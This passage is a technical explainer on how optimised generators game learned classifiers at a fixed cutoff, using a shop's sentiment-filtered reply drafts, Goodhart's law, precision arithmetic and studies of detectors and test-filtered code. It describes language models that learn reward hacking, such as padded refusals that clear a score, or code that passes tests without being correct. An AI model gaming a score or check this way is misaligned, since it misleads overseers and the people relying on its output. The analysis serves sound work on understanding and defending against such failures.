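# How optimised generators game learned classifiers at a fixed cutoff

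## Property, score, cutoff and generator

A learned classifier is a program that sorts texts, images or other inputs into categories, using numerical weights learned from labelled examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Many spam filters work this way, as do many programs that flag abusive comments or grade essays. Most of them first produce a score, which an operator turns into a yes or no by fixing a cutoff. If whatever writes the texts adapts to the score, it can game the classifier, which means producing texts that clear the cutoff without having the quality the builders wanted the classifier to recognise.

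A shop might use a language model to draft replies to customer email. A sentiment classifier scores each draft between 0 and 1 for "positive", and the system sends only drafts that score at least 0.9. The *property* is what the shop wants the classifier to recognise, which here is that a careful reader of the whole reply would call it positive. The *score* is the number the classifier assigns. The *cutoff*, also called the decision threshold, is the fixed minimum score for accepting a draft. The *generator* is whatever produces the outputs, which here is a language model but elsewhere may be a search procedure, a person or a firm.

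The classifier can err in either direction, scoring a warm reply 0.4 or a refusal 0.97. A draft that scores 0.9 or higher is a *genuine pass* if it really is positive and a *false pass* if it is not. *Precision* is the share of passes that are genuine. The shop sees how many drafts pass but learns the precision only if somebody reads them.

### Where the score comes from

In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their language processing textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe logistic regression, one of the simplest models for classifying text. The model turns a text into a list of features x₁ … xₙ, such as how often each word occurs. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results and a constant b to get z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The sigmoid function then converts z into an estimated probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

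The sum z is the *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log odds of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, and 0.99 to about 4.6. It is easier to see how a text reaches the cutoff in log odds than in probabilities, because each word's contribution adds to the rest.

Suppose, with invented weights, that the shop's classifier starts from log odds of 0.1, adds 1.2 for every "happy", 0.9 for every "thank" and 0.4 for every exclamation mark, and subtracts 1.5 for every "unfortunately". The draft "Thank you for writing. Unfortunately we cannot refund your order." has log odds of −0.5 and a score of 0.38, so it stays in the outbox. A padded version reads: "Thank you for writing! Unfortunately we cannot refund your order, but we are happy you chose us. Thank you, and have a happy day!" It has log odds of 3.6 and a score of 0.97. The customer still gets no refund, and a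 careful reader would still call the message a refusal.

Training sets the weights. People label texts, such as film reviews, as positive or negative, and a fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The procedure uses only the texts and their labels, so any word that appears mostly in positive examples, for whatever reason, can get a positive weight. Neural classifiers learn their own features instead of taking a given list, as logistic regression does, but their last step is usually much the same. The cutoff is a separate decision. The classifier in an earlier version of the textbook chapter, *Logistic Regression*, returns the label with the higher probability, which means a cutoff of 0.5 when there are two labels. The shop chose 0.9 because it wanted to be more careful.

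### What test accuracy covers

Builders usually report how often a classifier is right on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The test set nearly always comes from the same source as the training set, so the accuracy figure holds for texts from that source.

A classifier that is accurate on texts like its training data may be much less accurate on others. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports an experiment in which people revised IMDb film reviews to flip the sentiment while changing little else. A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, not far above guessing. The same kind of network trained on the revised reviews classified 89.1% of those correctly and 62.5% of the originals. Training on both sets together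 gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revisions. BERT, a larger network already trained on a great deal of general text, lost less accuracy on the sentiment task, so part of the drop was due to the weaker models of the time.

Film genre was part of the explanation. It helped to predict sentiment in the original reviews, and the classifiers learned this. Genre was a *spurious cue*, a feature that raises the score because it accompanied the property in the training data, without being part of that property. The size of a feature's weight does not show whether the feature is spurious or genuine. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) fitted logistic regressions to film reviews, Kindle reviews and toxic comments, and selected the words with weights above 1.0 or below −1.0. It then needed a sample of those words labelled by hand as spurious or genuine to train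 a second classifier to sort the rest. One word with a weight of 1.0 is enough to raise a draft's score from 0.77 to the shop's cutoff of 0.9.

### Pressure on the score

So far the classifier's scores have not affected the generator's output. The shop could change that by having the generator write twenty drafts per customer and sending the highest-scoring one, or by retraining the generator to make high-scoring drafts more likely. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly such selection or training favours a high score. The *reference model* is the generator before any optimisation.

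*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the optimised generator's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the optimised generator favours replies that the reference model seldom wrote. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models exploit the scores they train on, describes the standard practice of subtracting a multiple of this divergence from the score during training to keep the generator near its starting point.

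A *frozen classifier* is not retrained while the generator adapts to it. A *held-out classifier* is a second classifier that measures the same property but is not used to optimise the generator. The shop might keep one as a check, because wording that fools one classifier may not fool another.

Optimisation pressure matters because it changes which texts the classifier scores. Wang and colleagues write that a high score goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then moves the generator towards kinds of output that were rare in the classifier's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial correlates of quality. Test accuracy measured at the start, for example on film reviews, does not predict how well the classifier scores these outputs.

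### What a rising pass rate can mean

Suppose the share of the shop's drafts that pass the 0.9 cutoff rises from 40% to 60% in a month. The replies may have improved, in which case most of the extra passes are genuine. Perhaps the shop relaxed its refund policy and has more good news to give, or the model learned to answer the question before apologising.

Or the classifier may be making more of its ordinary mistakes because the mail has changed. In December, customers write about presents, more drafts include "happy holidays", and some refusals pass the cutoff even though nobody has optimised the generator. These false passes count as ordinary error because the reference model would produce them too if given the same mail.

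The remaining possibility is gaming, where selection or training on the score has moved the generator towards drafts that the classifier gets wrong. The padded refusal is a typical example. The pass rate alone cannot separate these explanations, and all of them may apply in a single month. Ordinary error and gaming are also harder to distinguish when the shop redraws until something passes, because each redraw is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake, even though redrawing adds no new kind of mistake.

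"Reward hacking", the usual term in machine learning, often has a narrower meaning than gaming a cutoff. Wang and colleagues use it for cases where optimisation raises the score and degrades the true objective. A generator can game a cutoff without making anything worse on average, if it keeps writing the same refusals as before but gets more of them through. That is still a problem for the shop, because the cutoff was meant to stop those refusals.

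A generator can game a classifier without intending to. A training procedure that makes high-scoring drafts more likely has no information about why they scored high. If padded refusals score well, they become more common, whether or not the model represents the classifier or its developers have noticed the pattern. A person who has worked out which words raise the score may game the classifier intentionally, but the resulting false passes look the same.

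### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The general idea is older than text classifiers and comes largely from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in the statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, traces the first reference to the "law" to his paper on British monetary management. In his own account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited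 observation.

Goodhart's law, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, concerns regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. It is easy to confuse with the familiar warning about spurious correlations, and classifiers are open to both problems. A sentiment classifier that relies on genre has learned a spurious correlation, because genre is not part of sentiment. "Thank you" may be a good sign of a friendly reply as long as no one adds it to get past a filter.

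The American psychologist Donald Campbell had the same idea independently and, according to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a schools experiment in Texarkana, where contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to items on it.

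The wording most people know came later, from other writers. Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its now-familiar form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart has since applied the idea to learned predictors. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a regression fitted to clean data whose inputs people later manipulate at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the manipulation, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Someone manipulating a feature with weight w gains w for each unit of change, so the best change is proportional to w, and it moves the prediction by an amount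 proportional to w². In the shop, the words with the largest weights would therefore attract the most padding and do the most damage per word.

### Four variants

The phrase "ceases to be a good measure" covers several mechanisms, and it is too strong as a general claim. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi point to formal work that distinguishes proxies worth optimising from proxies that harm the real goal when optimised. The common reference for the mechanisms is Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

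Manheim and Garrabrant's formal setup includes a cutoff. A regulator cares about a goal G(s), where s is a possible state of some system, but can observe only a metric M(s). The regulator picks a threshold c and permits a state when M(s) ≥ c. In the shop, a state is a draft, M is the score, c is 0.9 and G is the property, though the shop's property is a yes or a no, while their G can take any value. They name four ways the link between M and G can fail.

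- *Regressional*: selecting for a high metric also selects for the errors in it, which no inexact metric can avoid. A lukewarm draft passes because it happens to contain "we will be happy to forward your complaint".
- *Extremal*: selection reaches states unlike those in which metric and goal went together. A draft that consists of "Happy, happy, thank you!" scores 0.98 and tells the customer nothing, and no review in the training data looked like it.
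- *Causal*: the regulator acts on the metric, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. The shop appends "Have a happy day!" to every draft, and scores rise while the replies remain as positive or negative as they were.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the metric. An outside agency that earns a fee for each reply sent words its refusals so that they clear 0.9.

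The cutoff alone creates enough selection pressure to produce the regressional and extremal effects. These effects can occur without anyone intervening or having a goal, which is the formal counterpart of gaming without intent.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and a language model trained on the classifier's score is a good example. Its padded refusals may be extremal, because they are unlike the training data, and also causal, because the added words change the score but not the message. The adversarial category arguably fits too, since the paper includes in it a "cobra effect", in which a regulator adds the metric to an agent's goal and the agent finds a neglected factor that moves the metric. Training on a score has the same structure, even if the shop that set it up has no opponent.

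## What a pass at a fixed cutoff tells you

The shop wants to know the probability that a draft that passed has the property. This probability, called the precision, depends on three numbers. The *base rate* is the share of all drafts, passing or failing, that have the property. The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of drafts with the property that pass. The *false-positive rate* is the share of drafts without the property that pass.

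Call these π, t and f. Genuine passes then make up a share πt of all outputs and false passes a share (1 − π)f, so

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The same relation is simpler as a ratio of genuine to false passes, which equals [π/(1 − π)] × [t/f]. A pass multiplies the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π), by t/f. If t/f is above 1, a pass is evidence that the output has the property. If it is below 1, a pass is evidence against the property, and if it equals 1, a pass isn't evidence either way.

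Suppose the generator writes 1,000 drafts, of which 500 are positive, and the classifier has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Then 475 positive drafts and 25 negative drafts pass. Half of all drafts pass, and the precision is 475/500, or 95%.

Now the shop trains the generator on the score. Of the next 1,000 drafts, only 100 are positive, and 95 of them pass. The other 900 are refusals padded with a cue that gets 98% of them past the cutoff, so 882 pass. The pass rate has risen from 50% to 97.7%, while precision has fallen to 95/977, or 9.7%.

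A draft that passes is now slightly less likely to be positive than a draft chosen at random (9.7% versus 10%). Of the 23 drafts that failed, 5 (22%) were positive. The drop in the base rate and the rise in the false-positive rate both lowered precision. If the base rate had dropped to 10% and the false-positive rate had stayed at 5%, precision would have been 68%. If the false-positive rate had risen to 98% with half the drafts still positive, precision would have been 49%.

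### Why the rates change when the classifier does not

The classifier in this example is frozen, so each draft gets the same score as before. The false-positive rate changed because it is an average over the negative drafts the generator writes, and those drafts have changed.

Suppose 20 of the original 500 negative drafts were padded refusals. At a pass rate of 98%, they would account for about 20 of the 25 false passes, and the other 480 drafts for about 5. The 5% false-positive rate would then be an average of 98% on padded refusals, which were rare until training made them common, and about 1% on the other drafts. The true-positive rate is likewise an average over the positive drafts, so both rates depend on the classifier and on the *source*, meaning whatever supplies the outputs.

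Work on detecting AI-written text shows how much the true-positive rate can change. Here, a text passes when a detector flags it as AI-written, and a false pass is a human author wrongly flagged. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors to tell rewrites from originals and set each cutoff to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of rewrites just before Meta moved to its Muse family of models, but 3.8% of rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in that family.

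If one abstract in ten is a rewrite, that drop cuts the detector's precision from 92% to 30%, even though it wrongly flags no more people. Not every new model has this effect. A detector frozen after training on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards, but one frozen after training on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8. Vocabulary explains much of the difference. The more two models' word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85).

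The false-positive rate can also change when nobody is optimising against the classifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used the same 15 language models both to write solutions and to check them. The checkers accepted most correct solutions whichever model wrote them, but they rejected far fewer wrong solutions when the writer was a stronger model. Strong models' errors are harder to spot because they carry an early mistake through consistently, whereas weak models contradict themselves. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false-accept rate in its mathematics as "not a constant of the verifier". It concludes that the rate has to be measured on the generator's own errors, because a checker can be excellent on random errors and poor on those.

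### When a stricter cutoff helps

A shop that finds too many false passes may raise the cutoff. Suppose the higher cutoff passes 70% of the positive drafts and 95% of the padded refusals. That leaves 70 genuine and 855 false passes, so precision falls again, from 9.7% to 7.6%. The shop has removed 27 false passes but lost 25 of its 95 genuine ones.

Let t and f be the rates at the old cutoff and t′ and f′ those at the new one. Precision rises exactly when

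t′/t > f′/f,

that is, when a larger fraction of the genuine passes than of the false passes survives the change. The base rate cancels out. In the example about 74% of genuine passes survive and 97% of false ones, so precision has to fall. With the original generator, a cutoff that kept 70% of positive drafts and 1% of the others would have left 350 genuine and 5 false passes, a precision of 98.6%.

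Raising the cutoff removes the drafts that score between the old cutoff and the new one. The old precision is a weighted average of the precision among these drafts and the precision among those that remain. Raising the cutoff therefore increases precision if the removed drafts have a lower precision than the rest, and reduces it if they have a higher one. In the example, 25 of the 52 removed drafts, or 48%, are positive.

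A stricter cutoff always helps if outputs with higher scores are more likely to be genuine. This is usually close to true on data like the classifier's training data, so raising the cutoff is normally sound advice. Training a generator for the highest possible score can reverse the pattern, because padded drafts end up scoring higher than genuine ones. A writer who only needs to pass, and does so with the least effort, will instead score just above the cutoff, so raising it removes false passes until the writer adjusts.

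### Choosing a cutoff

The usual tool for choosing a cutoff is the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. It plots the true-positive rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) at each possible cutoff. A very low cutoff passes everything, which puts its point at the top right, and raising the cutoff moves the point towards the bottom left. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen output with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5.

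The ratio t/f is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the chosen point. A stricter cutoff raises precision if it makes that line steeper, as it does on a typical curve, which bulges towards the top left. The two points for the gamed classifier lie below the diagonal, and the stricter cutoff makes the line flatter, so precision falls.

Builders often choose a tolerable false-positive rate and set the cutoff to match. *IdeaLens* (2026), which detects AI-generated ideas in long texts, sets its cutoff so that 1% of 80,000 human-written documents score above it. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) chooses the cutoff that catches the most AI text while flagging at most 5% of the human texts used for tuning. Its eight detectors had false-positive rates between 4.75% and 5.00% on those texts.

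A cutoff can also be chosen to reach a target precision, but precision depends on the base rate in the tuning sample as well as on the two error rates. Choosing a cutoff for a target false-positive rate requires only examples without the property, provided they resemble the ones the classifier will later be used on. The shop could tune on the reference model's refusals and get its 5% false-positive rate, but the optimised generator writes different refusals, so that rate may not hold for them.

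Even ordinary variation in the texts can move the false-positive rate away from its target. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that one pooled cutoff gave very different false-positive rates for different kinds of human writing, and recommends calibrating and testing separately for groups such as non-native writers. *IdeaLens* measures this rate on every new set of human texts instead of assuming that it is still 1%.

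### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* on a source if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the drafts that score 0.9 are positive, and likewise for every other score. Precision on that source at a cutoff of 0.9 is then at least 90%, because every passing draft has at least a 90% probability of being positive.

The common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. Outputs are sorted into bins by score, and the error is the average gap between each bin's average score and the actual share of its outputs with the property, weighted by the number of outputs in the bin. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an error of 0. Among the gamed drafts that pass, the average score is at least 0.9 but the share with the property is 0.097, a gap of at least 80 percentage points.

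*Temperature scaling*, a standard way to correct an overconfident classifier, divides the log odds by a constant fitted on labelled data. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Scaling keeps the drafts in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change, and any padded refusals that outranked honest replies still do.

Calibration depends on the source for the same reason that the error rates do. It can fail even when only the base rate changes. Suppose the classifier is calibrated on a source where half the drafts are positive, and that share drops to 10% while positive and negative drafts each look as they did before. The odds that a draft is positive fall by a factor of 9. A draft that scores 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 on the old source and even odds on the new one, so half of these drafts are now negative. The shop could correct for this by moving its cutoff to about 0.988, the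 score at which a draft from the new source has odds of 9 to 1.

Changing the cutoff can't generally correct for a change in the outputs within a class. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to derive the gap between a trained classifier's boundary and the best boundary on new data. The gap is the same for every input if only the base rate changes, but it varies between inputs if fake images also look different from those in the training data. A new cutoff may still help in that case, but it shifts the boundary by the same amount everywhere.

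Researchers have found such failures repeatedly. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Ovadia and colleagues with showing that calibration gets worse on shifted data even where classifiers keep some of their accuracy. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network calibrated on two collections of images of the digits 0 to 9 had a calibration error of 1.54% on those two and 16.2% on a third collection of the same digits.

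### Two detectors and a new set of essays

In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) simulated deploying two detectors of AI-written student essays. One was a ModernBERT network trained with the ordinary classification loss. The other was DeBERTa, a larger network trained with a loss that rewards ranking AI texts above human ones at low false-positive rates. Thorat and Caines tuned the cutoffs on essays from their own dataset, then applied them to 3,958 human and 5,120 AI essays from other collections, some of them written in English by university students in South Korea.

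| Detector | Rule for the cutoff | Cutoff (0–100) | False-positive rate, tuning essays | False-positive rate, new essays | Precision, tuning essays | Precision, new essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | False-positive rate up to 5% | 0.02 | 4.86% | 94.69% | 88.27% | 56.25% |
| ModernBERT | False-positive rate up to 1% | 1.19 | 0.99% | 92.88% | 97.3% | 55.66% |
| ModernBERT | Default | 50 | 0.09% | 91.41% | 99.75% | 54.81% |
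| DeBERTa | False-positive rate up to 5% | 9.85 | 4.97% | 15.61% | 88.02% | 88.68% |
| DeBERTa | False-positive rate up to 1% | 70.48 | 0.99% | 2.98% | 97.29% | 97.48% |
| DeBERTa | Precision of at least 99% | 95.11 | 0.35% | 0.66% | 99.01% | 99.4% |

Thorat and Caines picked the ModernBERT detector because it did best on their own essays, but it flagged more than nine in ten of the new human essays at every cutoff. AI essays made up 56.4% of the new set, so a flag with 56.25% precision was no better than a guess from the base rate.

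Precision alone would make DeBERTa look better than it was. At the 5% cutoff its false-positive rate tripled to 15.61%, but precision hardly changed because the new set had about twice the share of AI essays. Precision would be lower for a teacher whose students mostly write their own essays. Thorat and Caines apply the 15.61% rate to the 75,000 papers that Vanderbilt University submitted to a plagiarism checker in 2022 and get about 11,700 false accusations.

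A stricter cutoff affected the two detectors' precision differently. Raising ModernBERT's cutoff from 0.02 to 50 kept 91% of its correct flags and 97% of its false ones, so precision fell by 1.5 percentage points. Raising DeBERTa's from 9.85 to 95.11 kept 89% of its correct flags but only 4% of its false ones, so precision rose from 88.68% to 99.4%.

Thorat and Caines attribute much of the contrast to the training loss. The two networks also differ, so comparing this pair cannot isolate the effect of the loss, but their wider results support a role for it. Changing the loss raised ModernBERT's score on the new essays from 27 to 50, and DeBERTa's from 60 to 89, on a measure of ranking quality over part of the ROC curve. A school could not have foreseen any of this from the tuning results. Some of the AI essays in the new set had been altered to evade detection, but ModernBERT did worst on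 the human essays, whose writers had no reason to imitate AI text.

### Misplaced cutoffs and scores that no longer rank

A cutoff can fail on a new source because it is too high or too low, or because the score no longer ranks outputs with the property above those without it. Choosing another cutoff fixes only the first problem. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors on disaster-related social media posts, distinguishes the two by testing each detector at its original cutoff, if it has one, and at a cutoff tuned on 6,000 texts from the new domain.

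Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, makes a similar separation for a fake-news classifier. On topics absent from its training data, the classifier still caught 95.0% of fake articles, down from 98.8%, but its precision fell from 99.3% to 70.1%. The share of fake articles (the base rate) had dropped from 46.1% to 11.9%, and the formula for precision implies that the false-positive rate had risen from about 0.6% to 5.5%. At the original base rate, precision would have been about 94%. Verma attributes most of the fall in the classifier's combined precision and recall score to the base rate and a miscalibrated cutoff, and a smaller part to a real loss in ranking. On a separately built collection of political claims, however, the AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57, which is too low for any cutoff to separate true claims from false ones well.

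Relocating a cutoff properly requires someone to read and label a sample from the new source. *Lev-3B* (2026) tried to move a cutoff without labels. It tuned a cutoff for spotting anomalies on logs from three computer systems, then moved it to a fourth by matching the score distributions. This changed how many entries the model flagged but did not correct the mismatch in what it counted as anomalous.

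Some cutoffs still work on a new dataset. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, sets cutoffs meant to keep the risk of omissions at or below 15%. When its developers applied cutoffs set on one dataset to another, the risk stayed within the target in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. They had set the cutoffs conservatively, and this margin offset most of the shift between datasets. But the datasets were ordinary collections of medical text, and no generator had been searching for text that would pass the cutoffs.

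### Models as decision gates

The same problem arises when software acts on a model's answer without a person checking it. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) examines *decision gates*, in which a program accepts the model's chosen option if its probability reaches a cutoff and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. The property here is that the chosen option is correct.

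One commercial model, Jev, had calibration errors of 0.033 on office workflows and 0.032 on sorting requests into 150 categories, but 0.251 on a group of social-science tasks. A correction fitted on other tasks could increase the error. Kev-9B's developers had fitted its temperature on questions with few options, and this correction raised the model's calibration error on the 150-category task from 0.051 to 0.377.

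Rafe and Das then chose cutoffs on held-out data, aiming for a 5% error rate among accepted decisions. On the 150-category task, Jev accepted 93% of requests with an error rate of 4.9%, and on the workflows it accepted 17% with an error rate of 5.8%. Both error rates are close to the target. But when they included requests that belonged to none of the 150 categories, a cutoff chosen by the same rule let through 31% of those requests, all of them errors.

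They also tried a method that guarantees, with 90% confidence, an error rate of at most 5%. It tests 50 candidate cutoffs on calibration data and keeps the lowest one that passes a strict statistical test. On the 150-category task, this cut the share of accepted requests to 52.8%, with an actual error rate of 0.9%. The guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means they come from the same source in the same way. Training a generator on the score breaks that condition, as does writing several drafts and sending the highest-scoring one.

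## Drawing outputs until one passes

The shop can put pressure on the score without retraining anything, by letting the classifier choose among several drafts. *Rejection sampling* sends the first draft that passes:

1. Draw a draft from the generator and score it.
2. If the score is at or above the cutoff, send the draft and stop.
3. Otherwise go back to step 1, or hand the email to a person after a set number of failed attempts.

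*Best-of-n* looks at a fixed number of drafts and keeps the top one:

1. Draw n drafts and score each of them.
2. Pick the draft with the highest score.
3. Send it if it reaches the cutoff.

Research papers often leave out the last step. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for instance, defines best-of-n as picking, from n responses, the one scored highest by a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to score responses.

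Both methods send only drafts that the reference model could have written. Rejection sampling treats all passing drafts alike, so drafts that score 0.91 and 0.99 keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference model, while best-of-n favours the draft that scores 0.99. If the shop sets no limit on attempts, rejection sampling shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of ln(1/s), where s is the share of drafts that pass. The shift is therefore largest for the emails whose drafts pass least often.

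### Easy and hard emails

Suppose the shop gets two kinds of email in equal numbers. In type A, the customer asks where a parcel is, and the answer is usually good news. In type B, the customer asks for a refund that the shop does not give. A draft for type A is a genuine pass with probability 0.80 and a false pass with probability 0.02. For type B, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05. All other drafts fail.

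With one draft per email, precision is (0.80 + 0.01)/(0.82 + 0.06), or 92%. If the shop instead retries until every email has a passing draft, each type supplies half of the passes. Of these passes, 97.6% are genuine on type A (0.80/0.82) and 16.7% on type B (0.01/0.06), so precision falls to the average of the two, 57%.

Retrying does not lower the chance that a passing draft of either type is genuine. A type B draft that passes on the thirtieth attempt has the same 16.7% chance of being genuine as one that passes on the first. But retrying raises type B's share of the passes from 7% with a single draw to half.

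| Attempts allowed | Emails with a passing draft | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 92% |
| 5 | 63% | 81% |
| 20 | 85% | 64% |
| No limit | 100% | 57% |

For every 2,000 emails, a single draw produces 810 genuine passes and 70 false ones. Unlimited retries add about 332 genuine passes and 788 false ones. Whether the retries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false pass does.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the budgets in between, for a checker whose error rates may differ from task to task. If a draw is a genuine pass with probability g and a false pass with probability h, the chance of ending with a genuine pass within N attempts is

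[g/(g + h)] × [1 − (1 − g − h)ᴺ].

A perfect checker would give 1 − (1 − g)ᴺ. The paper proves that the difference from this, averaged over tasks, is at most N times the average false-positive rate, so with few attempts the checker does almost as well as a perfect one. In the shop, the difference is under one percentage point with two attempts and about 4 points with twenty. With no limit it is 43 points, and a trial run with two or three attempts would give the shop little warning of this.

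### Resampling code until it passes the tests

Programmers use the same method when they have a model rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model could match a strong one this way. They used two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each includes the original benchmark's tests, which they used as the filter, and a much larger set of hidden tests, which they used as a proxy for correctness. A false pass is a program that passes the original tests but fails the larger set.

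They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Models with higher single-attempt accuracy had a smaller share of false passes, and the relationship was close to linear. This limits how much resampling can help. If a strong model is right on its first attempt more often than a weak model is right when its program passes, no number of attempts will let the weak model catch up. Several of the models they tested could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

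In one false pass, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The program also converted each number to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored the results so that a correct program earned 1 point, a false pass lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. They replayed the 200 programs for each HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders to find the limit on attempts that gave the highest average score. When a false pass lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though extra attempts lost no points.

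The reason is the same as in the shop example. Most tasks were either easy or hard, and the hard ones were still unsolved after a few attempts. An appendix models this with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and Llama solves them 87% of the time, compared with 13% for the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

With these figures, 84% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct. When the first pass comes on the second attempt, the program is correct 58% of the time, and when it comes on the third, 42%. If accepting an incorrect program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best policy is to stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the best policy is not to use the model.

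False passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Much of the gap between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Unit tests are not learned classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter that passes some wrong outputs. The best number of attempts has to be measured for each filter and each generator.

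### When property and error are both normal

So far a draft has simply passed or failed. Best-of-n also depends on how high the scores go, and for that it helps to treat the property as a quantity: how positive a reply is, with 0 for the average draft. Write the score as

score = property + error,

and let property and error be independent standard normal variables. The score here is on an unbounded scale, like log odds, with a standard deviation of √2.

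Among drafts that score exactly 3, the property and the error each average 1.5, because they add up to the score, are independent and have the same distribution. Each likewise averages half the score at every other score, so the average property among drafts that pass is half their average score.

The average score of drafts that pass is √2 × φ(z)/Q(z), where z is the cutoff divided by √2, φ is the standard normal density and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. At a cutoff of 2, about 7.9% of drafts pass, and they average 2.64 in score and 1.32 in property. At a cutoff of 4, about 0.23% pass, and they average 4.42 in score and 2.21 in property.

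This is the regressional effect from Manheim and Garrabrant's list. On average, the score overstates the property in selected drafts by 1.32 points at the lower cutoff and 2.21 at the higher one. If the shop could select the top 7.9% of drafts by the property itself, their average property would be 1.87 instead of 1.32. Stricter selection by score still gives better drafts. If "positive" means a property above 0, precision is over 92% at the lower cutoff and over 99.7% at the higher one.

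Picking the highest-scoring of n drafts (best-of-n) works like a cutoff that rises with n. The highest-scoring of twenty drafts has an average score of 2.64 and an average property value of 1.32. Drafts that pass a cutoff of 2 have the same averages to two decimals. To match the cutoff of 4, the shop would need to pick the best of several hundred drafts.

### When the error has a heavy tail

Large values are very rare in a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 forum post, points out that a value at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. A very high total therefore most likely comes from a fairly high property and a fairly high error. Extreme values are less rare in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, whose upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high total most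 likely comes from a single huge error on an ordinary draft.

Suppose 99% of the shop's drafts have a standard normal error, as before, but 1% contain a pattern that makes the classifier overrate them. In that 1%, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1. Whether a draft contains the pattern is unrelated to how positive it is.

| Cutoff | Average property among passers | Share of passers with the overrated pattern |
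|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 26% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 97% |
| 20 | 0.1 | nearly 100% |

Moderate selection helps almost as much as in the normal case. As the cutoff rises past about 4, the drafts that pass get worse, until they are no more positive than drafts picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. As the cutoff rises, the average property among passers falls back to its average over all drafts if four conditions hold:

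- Property and error are independent.
- The property has a finite mean.
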